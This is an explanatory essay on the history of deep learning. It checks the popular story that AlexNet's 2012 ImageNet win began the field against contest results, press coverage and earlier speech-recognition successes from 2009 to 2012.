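# The overnight-success story of deep learning and what it leaves out

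## What is the overnight-success story, and what happened in 2012?

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers that learn their own features from data. Current systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and holding written conversations all use it. According to a familiar account of its rise, most AI researchers had given up on neural networks. Then, in the autumn of 2012, AlexNet, a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest by about ten percentage points, and AI changed course. Any version in which deep learning's rise is a single, unexpected event in 2012 can fairly be called an "overnight-success story".

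Nobody disputes the win, but the story also includes claims about what came before the contest, who did the work and how people reacted. Checking those claims requires a few terms and the contest's results.

### Neural networks and how they train

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its basic unit, a neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple fixed function to the total. AlexNet uses f(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a group of neurons at the same stage of the calculation, whose outputs become the inputs of the next layer. In an image network, the first layer receives the colour values of the pixels, and the last layer produces a score for each possible label.

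The weights start out as random numbers, so an untrained network gives worthless answers. Training corrects them by example. A program feeds in images with known labels, measures how far the output lies from the right answer (call this error E), and works out how much each weight contributed to it. Backpropagation is the procedure for that last step. As Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, explains for the Computer History Museum in California, it starts from the difference between the actual and the desired output and adjusts the weights layer by layer, from the output back towards the input. The rule for a single weight w, in its simplest form, is

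w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

where ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error grows as w grows, and η is a small step size. If raising a weight makes the error worse, the rule lowers it. AlexNet's makers applied a slightly refined version to batches of 128 images at a time and went through their 1.2 million training images about 90 times.

In an ordinary "fully connected" layer, every neuron has its own weight for every input. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so a single neuron looking at the whole picture would need 150,528 weights. A convolutional network needs far fewer because it applies the same small learned filters across the whole image. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so each has 363 weights. Each filter moves over the picture in steps of four pixels and gives a strong output wherever it finds its pattern, such as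 an edge at a certain angle. The design assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one part of the image is worth detecting in another, and that neighbouring pixels are the most closely related. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the 2012 paper that describes AlexNet, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton call these assumptions mostly correct for natural images. They expected that having fewer weights would make the network easier to train and only slightly less accurate.

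Even so, large convolutional networks had needed too much computation to train on high-resolution photographs. Graphics processors, or GPUs, made this training practical. These chips run many small calculations in parallel, which suits neural networks because training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers over and over. In 2007 the chip-maker Nvidia released CUDA, a programming system that made its GPUs much easier to use for work other than graphics.

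A benchmark is a fixed task with shared data and a shared scoring rule, so that researchers can compare methods. In an image benchmark, the organisers publish labelled images for training and test the systems on different images. A network with millions of weights can memorise its training set and still fail on new images. Researchers call this overfitting, and the separate test images reveal it.

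### The contest and its scoring rule

ImageNet is a database of about 14 million labelled images, which Fei-Fei Li's group published in 2009 after paying online workers to do the labelling. The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, uses a subset of the database. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' own history, reports that the contest had 1,000 categories and 1,461,406 images in 2010, while PASCAL VOC, the leading contest of the time, had 20 categories and 19,737 images.

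At that size it would have cost too much to label every object in every picture, so each image carries only one label. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a strawberry and an apple. Its label is "strawberry", but nothing in the picture shows which fruit the organisers had in mind. They therefore allowed five guesses per image. If a system guesses apple, lemon, strawberry, fig and orange, the image counts as correct, even though apple came first. If pomegranate replaces strawberry in that list, the image counts as an error, even though the picture does contain an apple.

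The top-5 error is the share of test images on which all five guesses miss. In symbols, let d(i, j) be 0 if guess j for image i matches the label and 1 if it does not. For N test images,

error = (1/N) · Σᵢ minⱼ d(i, j)

The minimum over the five guesses is 0 if any of them matches, so the formula counts an error only when all five are wrong. Top-1 error, a stricter measure, uses only the first guess. The organisers found that both measures ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 they used only top-5 error.

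Guessing five categories at random would give an error of 99.5%. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), a page by AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, describes an informal trial of human performance. Five people, a mix of the researchers and their friends, got between 74% and 89% of images right under the five-guess rule. The median was 81%, or an error of 19%. They had no time limit and no training, so this is only a rough guide.

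### The results from 2010 to 2012

The figures below come from ImageNet's 2010 results page, its 2012 page and the history by Russakovsky and colleagues. The Toronto team entered AlexNet under the name SuperVision.

| Year | Entry | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC-UIUC, winner | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE, winner | Hand-designed features, support vector machines | 25.8% |
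| 2012 | ISI, runner-up | Hand-designed features, linear classifiers | 26.2% |
| 2012 | SuperVision, supplied data only | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2012 | SuperVision, with extra data | Convolutional network | 15.3% |

A hand-designed feature is a recipe that a researcher writes for turning a patch of an image into numbers. The most common one in these entries, SIFT, records the directions in which brightness changes around a point. ImageNet (2011) lists Florent Perronnin and Jorge Sanchez of Xerox's European research centre as that year's classification winners, using a method called compressed Fisher vectors. A Fisher vector is a long list of numbers that summarises how the patches of one image differ from those of images in general. A classifier such as a support vector machine then learns to separate the categories using those numbers. In such a system, a person decides what to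 measure in an image, and most of the learning happens in the classifier. AlexNet took nearly raw pixel values as input and learned its filters along with the rest of the network.

The other 2012 teams mostly used variations of the Fisher vector recipe. The three best had error rates of 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%, all worse than the 2011 winner's 25.8%. (The comparison across years is slightly inexact because the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012.) AlexNet's lead over this group was unlikely to be due to the choice of test images. Russakovsky and colleagues redrew the test set at random thousands of times and computed 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet without extra data and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up. AlexNet also won a companion task in which a system has to mark where the object is, with an error rate of 34.2% on the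 supplied data, against 50.0% for the next team, from Oxford.

The winning network has eight layers with weights, five convolutional and three fully connected, and about 60 million weights. It was too big for the memory of one GPU, so Krizhevsky spread it over two consumer graphics cards, where one training run took five to six days. Overfitting was a serious problem even with 1.2 million images. The team countered it mainly by training on random crops and mirror images of each picture and by using dropout, a recent technique that switches off each neuron in certain layers with a probability of one half at every training step, so that no neuron can depend on particular others. Removing any one convolutional layer made the results worse, though each held no more than 1% of the weights, and the team concluded that depth mattered. They added that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would be enough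 to improve the results further.

AlexNet has two reported error rates because the team submitted two sets of predictions. The 16.4% entry averaged the outputs of five networks trained only on the contest's training images. The 15.3% entry added two networks that the team had first trained on the whole Fall 2011 release of ImageNet, with some 22,000 categories, and then adjusted to the contest's 1,000. The runner-up used no such extra data, so 16.4% is the better figure for comparing methods, and Russakovsky and colleagues use it when they chart the winners year by year. In their abstract, Krizhevsky and colleagues compare 15.3% with the runner-up's 26.2%. AI Impacts repeats the 15.3% and compares it with 28.2% for 2010, giving no figure for 2011. AlexNet's lead over the runner-up is 9.8 points using 16.4% and 10.9 points using 15.3%, so both figures are close to the story's "ten points".

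A third figure, 17.0%, also causes some confusion. It is AlexNet's top-5 error on the 2010 test images. These were the only test images whose labels the organisers had released, so the team ran most of its experiments on them. The figure can be compared directly with the 28.2% error of the best 2010 entry, which was measured on the same images two years earlier.

The teams presented their work at a workshop in Florence in October 2012. According to the afternoon's programme (ImageNet, 2012), Li gave an overview of the results, the Oxford team and the Tokyo runners-up spoke, and the Toronto team spoke last, with 25 minutes before the general discussion.

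### Five claims inside the story

Those are the events. The overnight-success story wraps them in five further claims, each of which the historical record can support or contradict:

1. Neural networks had no notable success before 2012.
2. No deep network trained on GPUs had won a contest before AlexNet.
3. The method was new.
4. A few people did it.
5. Nobody expected the result, and the field converted at once.

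Writers state some of these outright. Others are impressions readers take from a short version, even where the writer knew better. Hsu's article helps distinguish the two because it is a careful retelling and Hinton reviewed the text.

Hsu states outright that the field converted, writing that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet and that almost all did afterwards. Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a "turning point" and report that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks. Hsu's account gives less support to the words "at once", because the veteran vision researchers in Florence were not convinced. A one-sentence summary of a year or more easily loses that detail. Hsu also does not write that nobody expected the result, though readers can infer it from the size of the gap and the modest circumstances in which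 the winners worked.

Those circumstances also support the claim that a few people were responsible. Hsu describes a computer with two Nvidia cards in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, and quotes Hinton crediting Sutskever with the idea and Krizhevsky with making it work. Hsu is making a narrow claim outright about who wrote and trained AlexNet. The story can also give the broader impression that three people brought about deep learning, but Hsu discusses the contributions of Li, the workers who labelled her images, and Nvidia.

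The claim that AlexNet was new is partly true. Hsu asserts that it brought deep networks, big datasets and GPU computing together "for the first time", which is a claim only about the combination. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their network had "a number of new and unusual features", and they cited several earlier convolutional networks in the same paper. Someone reading a one-line summary could easily mistake the combination and the features for a new method.

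The remaining two claims, that neural networks had achieved nothing before and that no GPU-trained network had won anything, come almost entirely from shortening the story. Hsu contradicts both by mentioning earlier successes in speech recognition and four contest wins by a Swiss laboratory's network. But he opens by saying that AlexNet kick-started today's prevailing approach to AI in 2012, and someone who reads or repeats only that sentence will leave out the exceptions. The organisers' history can be misread in a similar way. Russakovsky and colleagues wrote that 2012 was when "large-scale deep neural networks entered the scene", referring to large-scale object recognition. Without that context, the sentence seems to be about neural networks in every field.

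## Who tells the story, and how did it settle on one date?

The story took several years to settle on a single date. In the months after the Florence workshop, writers on deep learning reported successes from several laboratories, and they either included the ImageNet contest as one of these or left it out.

### The first year of coverage

Deep learning made the front page of the *New York Times* in November 2012, the month after the workshop. John Markoff's article was headlined "Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs", according to *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012), a notice from IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles. Yann LeCun of New York University, who developed convolutional networks at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s, appears in nearly every version of the story.

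Within a week, Steed (2012), in *Recent Developments in Deep Learning*, summarised Markoff's article for the Computing Community Consortium, a body that promotes long-range computing research. Steed picked out Apple's Siri, Google's Street View and a traffic-sign contest that a Swiss laboratory had won the year before, but did not mention ImageNet. The summary quotes LeCun on "a number of stunning new results", not a single one. It is too short to establish what Markoff's full article covered, or in what order, but it shows what a computing organisation thought worth passing on at the time.

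MIT Technology Review's *Deep Learning*, a long feature from April 2013, is more telling because it doesn't mention the ImageNet contest, although Hinton appears in it as a member of the team that won a contest run by the drug company Merck. Its example of image recognition was a Google network that had learned to recognise cats, among other things, from 10 million YouTube images. The network sorted images into 22,000 categories and was right 16% of the time, 70% better than earlier methods, and training it took 16,000 processors. The feature then described Google's speech recogniser for Android phones, a Microsoft lecture in China at which software transcribed and translated the speaker's words, and the Merck contest.

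Merck had asked entrants to identify molecules that could lead to new drugs. The magazine called the result a "surprise victory" in a field where few had expected deep learning to make an impact. So a story about an unexpected contest win was already in print by the spring of 2013, but it was about a different contest. The words "almost overnight" also appear in the feature, describing the drop in errors on Android phones.

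Toronto's own announcements had a similar balance. *Dropout*, the abstract for an invited talk at the 2012 NIPS machine-learning conference, mentions new records in object recognition and molecular activity prediction in the same sentence, then gives the Merck contest a paragraph to itself. When Google bought the company that Hinton and his students Krizhevsky and Sutskever had set up, the university's press office wrote in *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013) that the students had "dramatically improved the state of the art in object recognition", but named neither the ImageNet contest nor the network. The team had entered the network as SuperVision, and the name "AlexNet" came into use later.

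The contest did get prominent coverage in *Deep Learning Comes of Age*, a 2013 news article in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main professional society for computing. Andrew Zisserman, a vision researcher at Oxford, told the magazine that the improvement was "staggeringly impressive" and would have a big impact on his field. But the article puts Microsoft's 2011 speech-recognition result first and dates the revival of neural networks to about 2005. Around then, Hinton, LeCun and others worked out how to train a network's layers one at a time on unlabelled data before correcting the whole network with labelled examples. LeCun named this "unsupervised" training as a source of the excitement at the time. AlexNet didn't use it, so a reader in 2013 could easily have taken the ImageNet win for an offshoot of a revival that was already eight years old.

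### How 2012 became the dividing line

Two years later the leading participants gave the date in a review for *Nature*, one of the world's most widely read scientific journals. LeCun (2015) and his co-authors Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton began with a broad list of records in image recognition, speech recognition, the prediction of drug activity and the reconstruction of brain circuits. They were more specific about convolutional networks, which they wrote had been "largely forsaken by the mainstream computer-vision and machine-learning communities" until the ImageNet competition of 2012. In their reference list, they credited the AlexNet paper with precipitating the rapid adoption of deep learning in computer vision.

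Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory was behind the Swiss wins of 2011, quotes the "forsaken" sentence in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* and calls it misleading. Read strictly, the sentence is about what researchers paid attention to. With its qualifiers "largely" and "mainstream", it leaves open the possibility that convolutional networks were working well while most researchers looked elsewhere. Someone who repeats it without those qualifiers turns it into a claim about results, that nothing happened until 2012.

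Other dates remained in use. *Springtime for AI*, in Scientific American, describes the outlook for AI as changing "spectacularly" from 2005, when deep learning "began to come into its own". One likely reason that date became less common is its association with layer-by-layer training, which image researchers soon stopped needing. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) write that this kind of pre-training was historically important for overcoming the belief that deep networks were hard to train, but now matters much less for that purpose. They add that pre-training on unlabelled data has become very important for building large language systems. A history of chatbots could therefore reasonably start in 2005.

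Critics of deep learning also accepted 2012 as the date. In *Deep Learning*, an essay that sets out ten concerns about the approach, Marcus writes that papers such as the AlexNet one "reignited" the field. So the date can't be attributed only to the technology's promoters.

Some accounts also reversed the order of events. Communications of the ACM's article on Bengio, Hinton and LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award, placed mainstream acceptance in 2012, after the ImageNet win, and reported that the technology had "also seen breakthroughs in speech recognition" since then. *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, is blunter, saying that object detection improved "after years of nothing" and "then it brought with it speech recognition". But in an interview with Communications of the ACM, LeCun put speech first, then images, then language. The dated results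 support LeCun's order, since deep networks were already setting records in speech in 2009.

The University of Toronto's publications show the change within a single institution. Its 2013 press release did not name the contest. In a March 2019 piece about Hinton for the university, Sorensen (2019) called ImageNet the "big public breakthrough" with which deep learning "had finally arrived", and said the team had "shocked the computer vision community by almost halving the next-best error rate". The last phrase, or similar wording, recurs in the *Nature* reference list and in the 2021 lecture by the three award-winners. It is a little generous, since AlexNet's 15.3% error rate was 42% lower than the runner-up's 26.2%. The fairer comparison, with the entry that used only the contest's own data, gives a 37% reduction.

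The story could get shorter without its participants forgetting anything. In *Helping robots see the big picture*, LeCun recalls of the 2012 win, "That changed everything", and then describes everyone in machine vision dropping what they were doing. A writer can quote the first sentence and leave out the second, though LeCun's interview gives the events in the correct order.

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, who had written "largely forsaken" six years before their lecture, also show in it that the full version fits into a few paragraphs. Their passage on breakthroughs begins with early attempts to use neural networks for speech on special hardware. In 2009, two graduate students using Nvidia GPUs narrowly beat the best results on a standard speech dataset. Larger-vocabulary systems followed in 2010, and Google had a product on Android phones by 2012. The passage turns to ImageNet only after this,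 placing it "at about the same time". It credits Li's group for the data and Krizhevsky for his use of GPUs, and describes the network as basically the kind that LeCun and his collaborators had been developing for many years. The passage still omits the Swiss wins, but it contradicts the idea that neural networks had achieved nothing before AlexNet, and most of the idea that the method was new.

### One eyewitness account beside the record

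The most vivid retelling comes from an anonymous computer-vision researcher interviewed in March 2018. The sociologists Cardon, Cointet and Mazières open *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), their history of neural networks, with the researcher's account of the Florence meeting, an episode they say "has become legendary". The figures in the right-hand column below come from the contest's published results and the AlexNet paper, and the personal details come from Hsu.

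| Detail | The interviewee in 2018 | The record |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of the best three rivals | 27.03%, 27.18%, 27.68% | 26.2%, 27.0%, 27.1% |
| Winner's error | 17% | 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra data |
| Winning margin | 10 points | 9.8 or 10.9 points |
| Size of the network | 100 million parameters | About 60 million weights |
| The winner | A "guy from nowhere", "like he was 17" | A graduate student with a working convolutional network for a smaller image set |
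| Where he worked | A room where Hinton had locked him up | His bedroom at his parents' house |
| Hardware | "Huge machines" | One computer with two graphics cards |

None of the three rivals' figures matches the official results, although the two decimal places suggest that someone looked them up. All three are too high, by between 0.2 and 0.8 of a point. The winner's 17% is also too high, so the errors roughly cancel and the margin still comes out at ten points. The story depends on that margin, which was still right after five and a half years of retelling even though the individual figures were wrong. The 17% may come from the AlexNet paper, which reports a 17.0% error for the network on the 2010 test images, but this is a guess.

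The personal details change more in the retelling, and nearly all the changes make Krizhevsky younger, more ignorant and more isolated than he was. In one version he is a boy genius whose professor lets him out of a locked room when the program works. In Hsu's account, however, a fellow student, Sutskever, persuaded him to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written the code for a convolutional network on GPUs and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures. He then spent about a year adjusting and retraining the ImageNet version.

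Much of it is obviously comic exaggeration, but other accounts agree that the room was packed, that Li was in the audience and that LeCun got up to speak. Cardon and colleagues use the interview as evidence that the vision researchers were surprised, mocked the newcomers and worried about the future of their own methods, and it is good evidence of that. But they print no correction beside the figures, so a reader who takes the contest results from their first page will repeat wrong ones.

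The interviewee also remembers Li asking LeCun whether these models really differed much from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. LeCun answered that they were "exactly the same" and that "we won all the competitions with them". The wording may be no more reliable than the percentages. Still, the most theatrical version of the overnight-success story includes a leading participant saying, on the day, that the method was not new and had won before.

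Cardon and colleagues then trace a much longer history, in which neural networks compete for decades with the "symbolic" approach, where programmers give a machine explicit symbols and rules to reason with. They collected about 106,000 publications on neural networks and 66,000 on symbolic methods, and compared how often researchers cited each group. Neural networks pulled clearly ahead again in the mid-1990s. This casts doubt on the loose claim that science as a whole had given up on neural networks by 2012. It doesn't contradict the narrower "largely forsaken", because the search took in every discipline that uses the term "artificial neural network" and would count, say, a paper by an engineer who fitted a small network to factory data. The citation counts can't show what vision researchers thought of convolutional networks.

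### Recent versions and their shared sources

In 2024 the journalist Timothy Lee published one of the fuller popular accounts, *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, in Understanding AI. He credits three "visionaries": Hinton for the networks, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang for the chips, and Li for the data. This corrects the version in which three people in Toronto did everything, but the plot is much the same. Each of the three pursues an unpopular idea against near-universal doubt until they are proved right in October 2012.

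Lee describes the speech network that Hinton's group trained on Nvidia's chips in 2009 in his section on Huang, as part of an anecdote. Hinton told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards, then asked the company for a free one and was refused. In that context, the speech network is evidence that GPUs were useful. Readers would probably not guess that it was also one of the first successes of deep learning, three years before the field's supposed beginning.

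Lee and Hsu agree on most points, but both rely on Li's memoir, *The Worlds I See*, and on *Genius Makers*, a book by the journalist Cade Metz. Lee also quotes Li's September 2024 interview at the Computer History Museum, in which she said that neural networks, big data and GPU computing had "converged for the first time" in AlexNet. Six months later Hsu, a curator there, used the words "for the first time" about the same three elements. He may have reached the phrase on his own. Either way, because the two accounts rely on the same books, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

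LeCun's verdict in Florence also became broader in the retelling. Metz, whom Lee quotes, reports that LeCun stood up after Krizhevsky's talk and called the result "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Hsu writes that he "pronounced it a turning point for AI" and adds that he was right, which is easy to accept in 2025. But Hsu's paraphrase turns a vision researcher's judgement about vision, made to others in the field, into a prediction about all of AI.

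Study material for students compresses the story further. In RemNote's revision notes, *Deep learning*, the modern era "truly" begins in 2012, when AlexNet cut the ImageNet error from 26% to 15%. The notes have no authority as a historical source, but many people will first learn the story in this form, and the figures are correct to the nearest percentage point.

The big prizes don't fit the one-date story very well. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun won the Turing Award for breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing", a description that covers decades of work. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, whose best-known network dates from 1982. The 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, for modern machine learning, went to Bengio, Hinton, Hopfield, LeCun, Li, Huang and Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally, so it also credited work on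 data and hardware. Krizhevsky and Sutskever received none of the three prizes. Hinton ended his remark to Hsu about who did what with a joke, "and I got the Nobel Prize". The joke links the prize to AlexNet, but the prize honoured older work.

### Why this contest?

Few of these writers ask why the date stuck, so any answer is interpretation. The obvious one is that an origin story needs a day, a score, a winner and some losers, and a contest provides them all. Speech recognition is harder to summarize because it advanced from 2009 to 2012 at a university and several companies, on more than one dataset, and a writer who wants to describe that in one sentence has to choose among them.

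That can't be the whole explanation, because the other contests had all of this as well. The Swiss laboratory had a date and a score in 2011, and its program beat a human expert. Merck's contest, in the autumn of 2012, also involved Hinton's group and a surprising result, and for a while it had the press's attention. Yet neither Lee nor Hsu mentions it. Hsu explains the Swiss case by saying that the 2011 wins came on smaller datasets and did not move the field of computer vision. ImageNet was larger, and it ran again the following year under the same scoring rule. By then nearly all the entrants had switched to deep networks, so anyone could see the change in the published results.

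Later events probably did as much to settle the story on one date. According to Lee, Google paid $44 million for the Toronto team's company within months. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Nvidia's market value grew from under $10 billion in 2012 to more than $3 trillion in 2024. A journalist explaining any of these events has a reason to look for the moment when the people, the chips and the data first came together, and that search leads to Florence. In April 2013 only the purchase had happened, which may help explain why a magazine could publish thousands of words on deep learning and report the purchase without mentioning the contest.

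A simpler explanation is that the ImageNet win was the decisive result for computer vision, and people needed a year or two to see it. Both explanations could be true, and the few texts from 2012 and 2013 are not enough to distinguish between them. A date that people choose in retrospect can still be the right one. The problem is treating a date that suits computer vision as the start of deep learning in general.

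Once 2012 was established as the date, anniversaries, the network's name and a museum release helped to keep it there. Anniversaries need a year to count from, and VentureBeat's *10 years on, AI pioneers Hinton, LeCun, Li say deep learning revolution* counts from 2012, even though Hinton and LeCun insist in it that they had seen the revolution coming. The network became known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, and a museum released it with a photograph of the computer from his bedroom. Hsu writes that there have been many versions of AlexNet over the years, and that a team at Google had to help the museum work out which one to publish.

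## What had deep networks already achieved in speech recognition?

By October 2012, deep networks were transcribing speech in products from Microsoft and Google. The research behind those products had been producing results since 2009, which refutes the first claim in the overnight-success story, that neural networks had no notable success before 2012. The size of the success is harder to judge, because the network was only one part of a speech recogniser and the error rates mean little unless the reader knows which part.

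### How a recogniser worked in about 2009

A recogniser first cut the recording into overlapping slices called frames. A typical frame covered 25 milliseconds, and a new one began every 10 milliseconds, so a second of speech gave about 100 frames. The recogniser then used a fixed formula, designed by engineers, to turn each frame into about 39 numbers representing how the sound's energy was spread over low and high frequencies and how that spread was changing.

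The next job was to find the words most likely to have produced those frames. If w stands for a string of words and x for the frames, the recogniser looked for the w that makes

p(w) · p(x | w)

as large as possible. The first factor comes from a language model, which in these systems recorded how often words follow one another. The second is the acoustic part, the probability of the sound if somebody had said those words.

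To calculate the acoustic part, the recogniser looked up each word in a pronouncing dictionary, which spells it as a string of phones, or individual speech sounds. It represented each phone as a chain of states, usually three, roughly for the phone's beginning, middle and end. A hidden Markov model held the probabilities of staying in a state or moving to the next, so the same word could match fast or slow speech. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser observes only the sound. A phone also sounds different depending on its neighbours, so the larger systems modelled each phone separately in each context and pooled the states that sounded alike. Speech researchers call these pooled states senones, and a big system had thousands.

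That left one calculation, a score for every frame against every state. How probable are these 39 numbers if the speaker is halfway through an "ah"? The standard method was a Gaussian mixture, which describes the frames belonging to a state s as a weighted sum of bell curves:

p(xₜ | s) = Σₖ cₖ · N(xₜ; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here xₜ is the frame at time t, and each curve N has its own weight c, centre μ and spread Σ. Mixtures were easy to fit and to train on many computers at once. But they worked best when the numbers in a frame were roughly independent, so they gained little from using several neighbouring frames together. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) gives this as one of the main differences between mixtures and deep networks, which handle overlapping information well.

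### The part that the network replaced

The deep network took over the scoring of frames and left the rest of the recogniser in place. Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2012), in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, set out the procedure, which in outline runs as follows:

1. Train an ordinary recogniser with Gaussian mixtures.
2. Use it to line up each training recording with its known transcript, so that every frame gets a state as its label.
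3. Pre-train the network one layer at a time on the frames, without the labels.
4. Add an output for each state, and train the whole network by backpropagation to predict the state of the middle frame in a window of 11.
5. Put the network's scores where the mixtures' scores used to go.
6. Label the frames again with the improved recogniser and repeat from step 4 for as long as accuracy rises.

Step 5 needs a small conversion. The network gives p(s | x), the probability of a state given the sound, while the hidden Markov model needs p(x | s). By Bayes' rule,

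p(x | s) = p(s | x) · p(x) / p(s)

and p(x) is the same for every choice of words, so the recogniser can ignore it. In practice the program divides the network's output by the frequency of the state in the training data. Dahl and colleagues found this very important when recordings contained long silences, since a network trained on a great deal of silence is otherwise biased towards predicting it.

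Researchers had been combining neural networks with hidden Markov models in this way since the late 1980s. Those networks usually had one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), and their gains over Gaussian mixtures were small. Around 1999, many groups switched to using a network to compute extra inputs for a Gaussian system. Neural networks therefore remained in use in speech recognition, but for a decade they mostly supplemented Gaussian systems. The new networks had more layers, predicted senones directly and were trained on GPUs.

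### From single sounds to telephone conversations

The first result came from TIMIT, a small and carefully labelled collection of recorded sentences. The task was to recognise phones, the individual sounds of speech, rather than words. In 2009, *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, by Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, reported an error rate of 23.0% on the standard test of 24 speakers. The best earlier result was 24.4%, so the relative error reduction, which is the fall divided by the earlier rate, was 1.4/24.4, or about 6%.

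That was a modest gain, and the 23.0% came from the version that did best on the test speakers. The versions performed almost equally well on the separate speakers used for tuning. But every four- or five-layer version in the paper's tables scored below 24% on the test, so the network's lead did not depend on a lucky choice of version. More importantly, Hinton and colleagues write that another team made a similar improvement on TIMIT at about the same time using established techniques. In 2009, deep networks performed as well as the best older methods, or slightly better.

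George Dahl then took the approach to Microsoft Research as an intern, where the team applied it to voice search on mobile phones. They used real queries spoken to Bing's service in 2008, with music, accents and background talk. The vocabulary was 65,000 words and the training set was 24 hours of speech. A typical query was about two words long, so the team measured the share of whole queries transcribed correctly. The Gaussian system got 63.8% right and the deep network 69.6%, which meant 16% fewer errors. The result first appeared in *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs* (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2011). The journal version came out in January 2012, but the team had submitted it in September 2010, two years before the ImageNet result. Dong Yu, one of the Microsoft researchers, recalls in Microsoft Research's *DNN Research Improves Bing Voice Search*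 that he "did not sleep that night" when he saw the effect.

The fuller paper shows where the improvement came from. On the tuning data, the Gaussian system got 65.5% of queries right. A network with a single hidden layer, predicting senones, reached 68.1%. Using five layers raised that to 70.3%, and better frame labels and some tuning brought it to 71.7%. By this count, adding layers accounted for 2.2 of the 6.2 points gained, and switching to a shallow network that predicted senones accounted for 2.6. GPUs made the experiment feasible. Training the best system took about four days on one GPU and would have taken about three months without it.

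Depth mattered far more on Switchboard, a public collection of telephone conversations. In October 2010 Yu described the Bing work on a visit to Microsoft's laboratory in Asia, where Frank Seide took an interest and the two began to scale it up. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, cut it from 27.4% to 18.5%. They call this a 33% relative improvement, though the rounded figures give 32%. They presented the paper in Florence in August 2011, more than a year before the ImageNet workshop met in the same city.

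Hinton and colleagues report the intermediate results. A network with one hidden layer that received one frame at a time had an error rate of 29.4%, higher than that of the Gaussian mixtures. Adding the neighbouring frames to its input reduced this to 25.7%. A network with seven hidden layers and the same number of weights, about 45 million, reached 19.6%, and refinements accounted for the remaining improvement. Pre-training, which had started the revival of deep networks, lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point.

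The 27.4% baseline came from a system that had trained on the same 309 hours of speech as the network and transcribed each call in a single pass, without adjusting to the speaker. A more elaborate Gaussian system, which adjusted to speakers, made several passes and trained on 2,000 hours of speech, had an error rate of 18.6%. Seide and colleagues matched that result with less than a sixth of the data and a much simpler procedure, so the 32% improvement overstates their advance on the best speech recognition of 2011.

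### Five large tasks

The November 2012 article by Hinton and colleagues gives the shared views of groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. It collects the companies' results on five large tasks, one of which has two test sets. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Task | Training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, first test | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
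| Switchboard, second test | 309 hours | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 hours | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (whole queries) | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| English broadcast news | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The deep network beat the Gaussian system on all five tasks, but by very different amounts. Google's 23% gain is probably the most impressive, because the network beat the company's best Gaussian system, which had trained on far more speech. The two smallest gains were on YouTube and broadcast news, where the Gaussian system already adjusted to individual speakers. One plausible reason is that a deep network learns to ignore many of the differences between speakers, so it improves less on a system that has already removed them. This explanation is only tentative, because there were just five tasks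 and they differed in many other ways.

The Google figures come from *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, which Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues presented in September 2012. Google's existing recogniser, rather than people, produced most of the transcripts of the training speech, and the team kept those it had transcribed with high confidence. Computing was still the bottleneck, as one pass through the voice data took about 321 hours on a GPU.

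### In use before October 2012

On 14 June 2012, Microsoft announced that its Audio Video Indexing Service now used the algorithms from the Switchboard paper, and claimed to be the first company to put a deep network for speech into a commercial product. The announcement, *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* (Knies, 2012), reports a relative error reduction of 10% to 20% over the best Gaussian systems. This is well below the 32% on Switchboard, probably because the best Gaussian systems adjusted to the speaker.

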